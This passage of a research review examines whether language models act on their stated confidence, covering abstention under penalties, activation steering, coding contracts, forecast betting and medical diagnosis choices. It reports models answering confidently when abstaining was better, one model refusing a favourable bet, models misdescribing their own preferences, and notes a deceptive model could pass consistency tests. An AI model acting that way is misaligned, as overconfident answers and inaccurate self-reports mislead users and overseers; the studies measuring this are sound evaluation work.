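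| Points lost for a wrong answer | Decision threshold | Average score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 |

In the last row, the 90% chance of being right contributes 0.9 points and the 10% chance of being wrong costs 10.

Some tests set the threshold directly. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns *t* points. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above *t*. Setting *t* at 0.75 makes answering worthwhile in the same cases as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer and giving none for abstaining.

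When the penalty for an error is 100, a model has to distinguish answers that are 98% likely to be right from those that are 99.5% likely. Some models state 95% confidence for most of their answers, so they can't make that distinction. If such a model acted on its stated confidence, it would give all of those answers at a penalty of 4 and none at a penalty of 100.

### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues called their points game RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many disciplines). The prompt stated the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining, then asked for the model's best answer and its confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points.

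Wang and colleagues then compared each model's decisions with those implied by its stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the two matched. Regret is the number of points a bad decision is expected to lose, given the model's stated confidence. Dividing regret by 1 + *L* gives normalized regret, which is the distance between that confidence and the threshold. For example, answering with 90% confidence when the threshold is 99% has a normalized regret of 0.09.

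Neither measure depends on whether the stated confidence is accurate. A model that always answers and always states 100% gets a perfect score on both, however often it is wrong. The most informative measure is therefore normalized utility, the average number of points the model earned per question, divided by 1 + *L*. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that gets every answer wrong at a high penalty scores close to −1.

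Wang and colleagues report that the models kept answering almost all the questions as the penalty rose, and that their stated confidence hardly changed. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The last column shows what each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the decision threshold to its stated confidence.

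| | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized utility, model's decisions | Normalized utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule improved every model's score, but mainly by abstaining on most questions, so the improvement is weak evidence that the stated confidence was useful. The ECE on this test ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so the models were far less accurate than their stated confidence implied. Even with the outside rule, all ten models scored below zero, so never answering would have been better.

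The results on GPQA Diamond are harder to dismiss, because some models' stated confidence was fairly accurate there. At high penalties, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 68%, with an expected calibration error of 0.09. The confidence threshold for answering was above 90%, so it should have abstained almost every time, but its policy consistency was 0.5%. With a 10-point penalty, an answer that is 68% likely to be right loses 2.5 points on average. GPT-5-mini scored −0.18 when it made its own decisions and 0.01 with the outside rule.

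Using a model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer can also lower its score. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, but it was right about 97% of the time, so the outside rule withheld too many right answers. Averaged over all penalties, the model's normalized utility was 0.425 with that rule and 0.434 when it made its own decisions.

The prompt may partly explain the models' behaviour. Its scoring rule included abstaining, but it then instructed the model to provide its best answer, which could be read as a requirement to answer. Wang and colleagues tested a second prompt that instructed models to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second prompt also instructed models to give a best answer first.

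### Penalties with an explicit "I don't know"

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It made abstention more prominent by listing "I don't know" as option (E) on multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the model to maximize its expected reward. Four versions of the prompt set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and a fifth set no penalty.

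On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, no model chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 responses. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question on average by answering every question.

DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning on one maths problem shows how this can happen. The problem was ambiguous and carried a 5-point penalty for a wrong answer. The model noted both facts and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then wrote "But if forced to choose..." and gave a wrong number, although the prompt did not require it to choose.

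Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are less extreme. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from zero to 100, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both rates are still far too low for questions this hard, because a penalty of 100 justifies answering only when confidence is above 99%.

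### Does confidence affect abstention at all?

A model that ignores penalties might still abstain more often on questions where it is less confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B. The study also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

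In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers had converted to multiple choice with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each option and corrected it with temperature scaling. GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 needed 29.3, so both were very overconfident before the correction. In a separate prompt, the models rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale of phrases.

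In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry." It did not state a penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3 on 82.0%, Qwen on 43.8% and Gemma on 27.2%.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of abstaining is 50% at a confidence of about 77%, which they treat as the model's implied threshold. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect as the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search could find relevant text. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even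 after the analysis accounted for token probabilities.

GPT-4o was not good at withholding its mistakes. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. In the second phase it gave 434 answers, of which 134 were wrong. Perfect selection would have made all 434 right, since it had given 637 right answers in the first phase.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

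Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else causes both, so the third phase used activation steering, which changes the model's internal state directly. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions where its confidence was high and over 25 where it was low, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower that confidence.

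Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% when Gemma answered about a third of the questions to 53.7% when it answered 93%.

The experiment shows that an internal signal related to confidence affects abstention, but the signal may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option. The difference in activations therefore partly reflects the model's tendency to abstain, so it is unsurprising that adding it affects abstention.

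Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is partly circular, because their measure of the shift includes the change in the abstention option's probability, and Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most probable one. Kumaran later studied whether such confidence signals track correctness or only commitment to an answer.

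### Results with instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so the models did not have to work it out from a penalty. The prompt instructed the model to rate its confidence silently, then answer if its confidence was above the threshold or choose an option for seeking help if it was below.

The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But the models did not apply the rule accurately. The table shows the threshold at which each model would abstain half the time on a question where it has 80% confidence, according to the fitted curves. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at 80%.

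| | Threshold at which it abstains half the time | Rise in that threshold per extra point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 1.05 |
| Exact rule | 80% | 1.00 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the right switching point, but its behaviour changed very gradually around it. Even when the threshold is 39 points below the switching point, the fitted curve gives it a 27% chance of abstaining. GPT-4o abstained far too often at low thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. It should have answered every question, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about one percentage point for each 10-point rise in the threshold.

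Gemma's results depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that led it to abstain on every question.

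The chosen wording means almost the same as the original, which failed. It replaces "if you are more than" a given percentage confident with "Should your confidence be above" that threshold. Gemma can therefore respond to a stated threshold, but the results from the chosen prompt do not show how often it would do so with ordinary wording.

### How both findings can hold

RiskEval tests whether a model's decisions change when the penalty for a mistake changes. The second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study keeps the instructions the same and compares questions on which the model is more or less confident. A model's decisions could depend on its confidence without responding to the penalty. With a fixed threshold of 77%, for example, a model would abstain on the questions it was least sure of, and these would be the same questions whether the penalty was 1 point or 100.

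To respond correctly to a penalty, a model has to answer the question, estimate the chance that its answer is right, and weigh that chance against the penalty. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether models can do the last step in isolation. In one setting, a right answer scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. On GPQA questions, models from 2024 refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers removed the question and offered a gamble with the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

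The models could therefore reason about payoffs, but often didn't when they also had a question to answer. Wu and colleagues then used separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision. With an 8-point penalty on MedQA, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Always refusing would have scored 0, so the model was choosing fairly well which questions to answer. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt raised the score only to 0.17.

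Splitting the task worked less well on harder questions. On GPQA with the same penalty, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still much worse than refusing everything. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved but stayed below zero. Models also sometimes refused when answering was the better choice. In one example, a model was 95% confident and faced an 8-point penalty for a wrong answer, so answering would have earned 0.55 points on average. It refused because it judged the possible loss too large.

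### The same model under different prompts

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because GPT-4o took part in several of these experiments. The table compares its abstention rates.

| Study | Questions | Rule in the prompt | Threshold it implies | GPT-4o abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | MedQA | Wrong answer loses 100 points | 99% | 0% |
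| Mohamadi and colleagues | GPQA | Wrong answer loses 100 points | 99% | 20.8% |
| Kumaran and colleagues | SimpleQA, four options | Be careful, as there may be no correct answer | None stated | 56.6% |
| Kumaran and colleagues | SimpleQA, four options | Seek help if less than 10% confident | 10% | 47% |

GPT-4o abstained more than twice as often under the most lenient threshold as under the most severe penalty. The questions account for some of this, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts that a model either can or can't recall. The format may also matter, because Mohamadi and colleagues asked models to think step by step before choosing, while Kumaran and colleagues required GPT-4o to reply immediately with a single number. A model that has just written out an argument for an answer may be less likely to withhold it, but no experiment here varied the format alone.

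Moon varied both the wording and the threshold on the same questions to separate their effects. The main tests used 500 short trivia questions and 12 versions of four small open-weight models, saved at different stages of post-training. In the comparison below, every prompt stated a threshold as the number of points for abstaining, and half also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained and includes some of the larger models Moon tested.

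| | Threshold 50%, no added line | Threshold 90%, no added line | Threshold 50%, added line | Threshold 90%, added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

The added line had a very large effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold, although the rule requires the opposite. Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. Stating the rule as a points penalty with a 75% threshold produced 24% abstention, while giving permission to abstain with no threshold produced 55%.

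A steady abstention rate could be correct if a model gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, since it should then abstain at all these thresholds. Moon accepts that this could explain the results with the added line, but the models would then have been far too pessimistic. An outside rule based on corrected P(True) scores answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold and was right on 71% of those.

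That defence fails without the added line. Raising the threshold should turn some answers into abstentions and never the reverse, unless it also changes the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Across five thresholds, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version broke it on 40%.

### Comparing a given probability with a threshold

If models struggle only with turning a penalty into a threshold, they should do well when the prompt gives them both the threshold and the probability of being right. Moon tested this on 50 questions. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, if the stated probability is 70%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%.

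Moon's measure is 1 for a model that follows this rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.04. When the task included no question or answer, they scored 0.18, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle a plain gamble better. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did fairly well even when shown their own answers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge the probability themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points (see the table above).

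So the difficulty goes beyond calculating penalties. Some small models can't compare two numbers when a question is present, and others can compare them but don't apply the comparison to their own uncertainty. Some small models also gave weight to their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, which may have lowered their scores.

Stronger models seem more responsive. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains, so they either answered too often or chose the wrong questions to answer. On a similar set of questions, the final versions of Moon's small models also scored worse than always abstaining, and none abstained noticeably more at 90% than at 75%. Most of the models in RiskEval were their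 developers' smaller or faster versions, so the strongest models of 2026 may adjust how often they abstain more than RiskEval's nearly flat rates suggest.

An outside program can apply the threshold correctly every time, but its decisions still depend on the accuracy of the confidence it receives. At a threshold of 75%, Moon's outside rule did about as well as the models with the added line when the correction was fitted on the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, the rule did worse than always abstaining.

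### Abstention benchmarks

Many tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer from the information given. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, is the best-known example. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, its results showed that reasoning models often give a definite answer even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty.

Declining is the right response to an unanswerable question whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 100. A high score on a test of unanswerable questions therefore shows that a model can recognize a missing fact or a false assumption, but not that it can adjust to the penalty for an error. Testing the model's decision threshold requires answerable questions, asked under several different penalties.

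*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, TruthfulQA and HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, do not score declining to answer as a separate action on a leaderboard. Ordinary accuracy scores give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing cannot lower a model's score. The paper proposes scoring models at a range of thresholds and reporting their abstention rates alongside a proper scoring rule for the confidence in the answers they do give. The scoring rule is necessary because a model with inaccurate confidence can abstain at a reasonable rate and still misjudge which answers to withhold.

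Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. A model may say "I don't know" at once, or discuss several possibilities without settling on one. Moon counted abstentions with a language model that judged the whole reply, and again with a program that searched the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one reasoning model, the first method gave an abstention rate of 20% and the second gave 1%.

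## Do models' choices fit the probabilities they state?

Models act on doubt when they abstain, and also when they place bets, diagnose patients or take on coding jobs. Researchers can compare each of these choices with the probability the model states, but the comparison is difficult because a choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs.

### Why one choice can't reveal a probability

Suppose a model refuses a bet that pays it a dollar if it rains tomorrow and loses it a dollar if it doesn't. It may give rain less than a 50% chance. Or it may give rain a 60% chance but treat losing a dollar as twice as bad as winning one is good. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so refusing is the right choice.

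Offering more bets on the same event doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model always has one dollar to lose, and it accepts only when the prize is above a certain amount, *G* dollars. At that prize, the possible gain just balances the possible loss:

$$pG = (1-p)\lambda$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to rain and *λ* is how much more a lost dollar matters than a won one. If *G* is 2, the choices fit a probability of 33% with *λ* at 1, 50% with *λ* at 2, and 67% with *λ* at 4.

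A model's choices depend on both its preferences and the probabilities it assigns, so researchers need to know one to infer the other. RiskEval and similar tests specify what the model should maximize and assume that it tries to. Some other studies state the odds in the prompt, which leaves only the preference unknown. Others treat the model's stated probability as its belief and work out which preference would explain its choices. Researchers can also look for patterns that should appear whatever the model prefers.

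### Choices with stated odds

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ* (how widely the returns vary), and the model replied with a single letter. They then fitted each model's choices with a simple formula for the value of a portfolio:

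$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A larger *β* means a model is more risk-averse. *β* was above zero for all 12 models but varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The formula predicts that, between a portfolio returning 12% with a standard deviation of 30% and one returning 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, Qwen3-8B would choose the first and Ministral the second, although both have the same information about the odds. A refused bet is therefore stronger evidence of doubt from some models than from others.

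These preferences were fairly orderly. The models never preferred a portfolio that was worse in both return and risk, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the strength of a preference changed with details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the addition of a third portfolio that was clearly worse. Such changes affect the choice mainly when two options are almost equally attractive.

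A model's preferences can also change while the odds stay the same. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with stated odds. It normally chose the option with the higher expected value, and it gave losses little of the extra weight that people do. When prompted to act as if mildly afraid, it never gambled.

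Even this result doesn't completely separate belief from preference. Tak and colleagues could describe the effect of fear either as placing a lower value on large gains or as treating the stated probability of winning as smaller than it was. The model also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds. Most real decisions have unknown odds, so a preference measured with stated odds may not apply to them.

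### Betting against a stated forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told seven models what to maximize and had them bet on a prediction market. Such a market sets a price for each outcome, which works as an implied probability. A bettor who wants the highest expected amount of money should stake everything on the outcome whose price is too low. One who wants to maximize the logarithm of money should stake less. If the bettor gives "yes" a probability *p* and the market gives it a lower probability *m*, the best share of the money to stake on "yes" is

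$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

In a warm-up task, the models bet on a fair coin, with the market pricing heads at 25% or 75%. With 100 dollars and a price of 25%, the logarithmic rule gives a stake of about 33 dollars on heads. Six of the seven models, all but Gemma 2 9B, bet on the right side every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models also staked exactly the right amounts.

The main test used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues recorded each model's probability for an event, both as a stated number and as a token probability. They then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model's bets matched the side implied by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often backed the opposite side on most questions. With the logarithmic goal, most models'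 bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

Seeing the market's probability could have changed the models' estimates, but that alone shouldn't reverse a bet. A model that first gives a probability of 80% and then sees a market at 40% might reasonably move to 60%. It should still bet on "yes", because 60% is above the market's 40%.

A model might also confuse a likely outcome with an underpriced one. If it gives "yes" a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%, the model should bet on "no", even though it thinks "yes" is more likely. A model that backs the more likely outcome would then count as betting against its own forecast. Each model backed the same side with both goals about 90% of the time, so the bets weren't random.

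Two further experiments did not depend on knowing the exact best action. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In the other, the user told them that their answer was wrong. A model should search and concede more often on questions where its confidence is lower. Most models did so moderately, but for some, confidence was almost unrelated to searching.

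Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Both figures are rough because they are based on seven models.

Pal and colleagues also report an average consistency of 0.61 for confidence measured by repeated sampling, 0.47 for token probability and 0.36 for stated confidence. This ranking is weak evidence that sampling predicts behaviour best, because they used sampling only in the experiment with user challenges and used stated confidence only in the other two experiments.

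### Coding tasks and contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a much closer fit between stated probabilities and choices. Its first experiment measured only the probabilities. Llama, GPT and Claude models were shown 1,140 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and stated their chance of solving each one, without attempting it. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before making the prediction.

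Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and also tended to be better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC, which measures how well a model makes this distinction, than several non-Claude models.

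In the second experiment, each model received nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined the offer. An accepted contract paid a dollar for correct code and cost a dollar for incorrect code. The model saw its results and running profit before the next offer.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used all 512 (2<sup>9</sup>) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted all of them or none would make no profit on average. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

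GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed over the nine contracts despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions fell somewhat but remained far too high, and its AUROC did not improve. By the fifth contract, however, it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profit had risen. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight gains in discrimination, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

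A model can earn more without getting better at telling the tasks apart. Suppose, for example, that it receives 100 contracts and accepts only when its stated probability is above 75%.

| | Solvable | Unsolvable | Stated probability at first | Stated probability after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 35 | 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 15 | 35 | 80% | 70% |

At first the model accepts every contract and earns nothing. After some failures, all its probabilities fall by 10 points, so it declines the second group and earns 35 − 15 = 20 dollars. Its AUROC is 0.70 before and after the drop, because the order of the two groups hasn't changed. Even after the drop, its average stated probability is 75%, although only half the tasks are solvable. The model could already distinguish better contracts from worse ones, but it profits from this only once some of its probabilities fall below the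 threshold.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the choices were rational given the stated probabilities. They grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far and found the threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions of every model. The researchers also worked out how much each model valued money. At the threshold *p<sub>T</sub>*, a model with a profit of *w* dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

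$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where *u* is the value the model places on a given profit. Suppose the threshold is 70% when profit is zero. If zero profit has a value of 0 and a gain of one dollar has a value of 1, then losing a dollar must have a value of −2.33. All the models came out as risk averse.

This evidence of rationality is weaker than it first appears. The researchers counted each model's preference for more money over less as a sign of rationality, but the equation gives this result for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so only the consistent use of a threshold needed testing. A model that accepts almost everything passes that test easily, because a very low threshold predicts nearly all its choices. The models also wrote their probability before their decision in the same reply, so the decision could follow from the number.

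The high thresholds may come from the prompt rather than a dislike of risk. It included instructions to decline contracts unless confident and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed them by treating its stated 70% as 50% would behave just like one that used the 70% unchanged but gave extra weight to losses. We can't tell from the choices which explanation is right, but in both cases the caution raised profits because the stated probabilities were too high.

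The third experiment measured confidence during longer tasks. Ten models attempted software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success again after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, where it caught up later. The models could gain nothing by giving up, so this experiment shows how stated confidence changes during a task but not whether a model would stop when its chances looked poor.

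### Two tests that work for any preference

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests two conditions that should hold if a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices. The tests don't require knowing the model's preferences.

The first is that the stated probability should include all the information about the outcome that the model uses to make its choice. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. It may diagnose some as ill and others as healthy because its choices are partly random. But if 45% of those it diagnoses as ill have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, its diagnoses contain information that the 30% leaves out.

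This works for any preference because the model has the same belief about all these patients, so each diagnosis has the same expected value for all of them. Any remaining differences in its choices should be unrelated to who is ill. This assumes that the model's preferences depend only on its diagnosis and the patient's true condition.

The second condition is that choices should shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With two possible actions, the more suitable one for ill patients should become more common. With a third action, such as declining to diagnose, its share may rise and then fall. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action *a* a weight *d<sub>a</sub>*, which is how much more the model values that action for an ill patient than for a healthy one. If *q<sub>a</sub>*(*p*) is the share of patients who receive action *a* when the stated probability is *p*, the following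 average should never fall as *p* rises:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

The researchers don't know the weights, so they search for a set that makes the average rise at every step. A model fails only if no such set exists.

The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, and those on fever and crying in children used probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability of the condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

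All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error. Negative figures mean adding the action made the predictions worse.

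| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the failures are small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes but less so for heart disease, where the action improved the predictions by at least 9.9% for every model. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the true frequencies didn't remove the failures.

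Rounding could cause some of these failures. If a model writes 30% for patients whose risk it would otherwise put between 25% and 35%, and diagnoses the riskier ones, its diagnoses will reflect differences in risk that the rounded number omits. Random variation between the two conversations could have a similar effect. Failing the test shows that the stated number doesn't fully summarize what guides the model's choices, but not that the model misreports its belief on purpose.

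The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly kept shifting in one direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the data could not rule out a stretch with no change. The only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout on fever, and the violation was small (−0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its choices match those of some roughly rational agent that believes the probabilities the model states. But a model skilled enough at deception could also pass.

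### Inferring what an error costs

A second study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used the same four models and medical tasks to infer the models' preferences. It took the stated probability as the model's belief and calculated how bad each outcome would have to be to best explain the model's choices. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences.

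Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If a model states a 30% probability of illness, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7, ruling it out 1.2 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. With these penalties, it should rule out the illness below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. Yamin and colleagues instead inferred the ratios between the penalties from the pattern of choices.

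The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's choices matched the best action for its stated probability under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier stated probability in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

| | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with stated probability in the prompt |
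|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own preferences poorly, generally overstating how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted penalties explain the models' choices better than these descriptions do, partly because the researchers selected them to match those choices. Some models also deferred on almost every case, which a very low penalty for deferring easily explains.

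Showing a model its own earlier probability made its choices more consistent but also changed its apparent preferences. It deferred less often, as if deferring carried a larger penalty. The same happened when the prompt gave the true probability. The researchers therefore could not predict the benefit of better probabilities by assuming fixed preferences. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26 under that assumption and 0.75 when they allowed the preferences to change as well.

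When a model was told which costs to use, the costs implied by its choices usually moved towards the instructed ones, but they often fell short or went too far. For GPT-5, the implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Other work also suggests that preferences inferred in one setting may not explain behaviour in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies. The rankings predicted new choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the value of an action in a game also depends on how far ahead a player plans and how it expects its partner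 to respond. A model's choices can therefore change while its preferences stay the same.

### One belief behind 16 replies

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat the stated probability as one imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief. They test whether a single number can predict how a model responds to many different prompts.

Nine models each assessed 500 cases in three domains. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts:

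- one asked for a probability as a number;
- two asked for a likelihood on a five-step scale or within a range;
- one asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, with no further rule;
- four told the model to act if the probability was above a given threshold;
- four gave the relative costs of the two kinds of error;
- four offered a bet.

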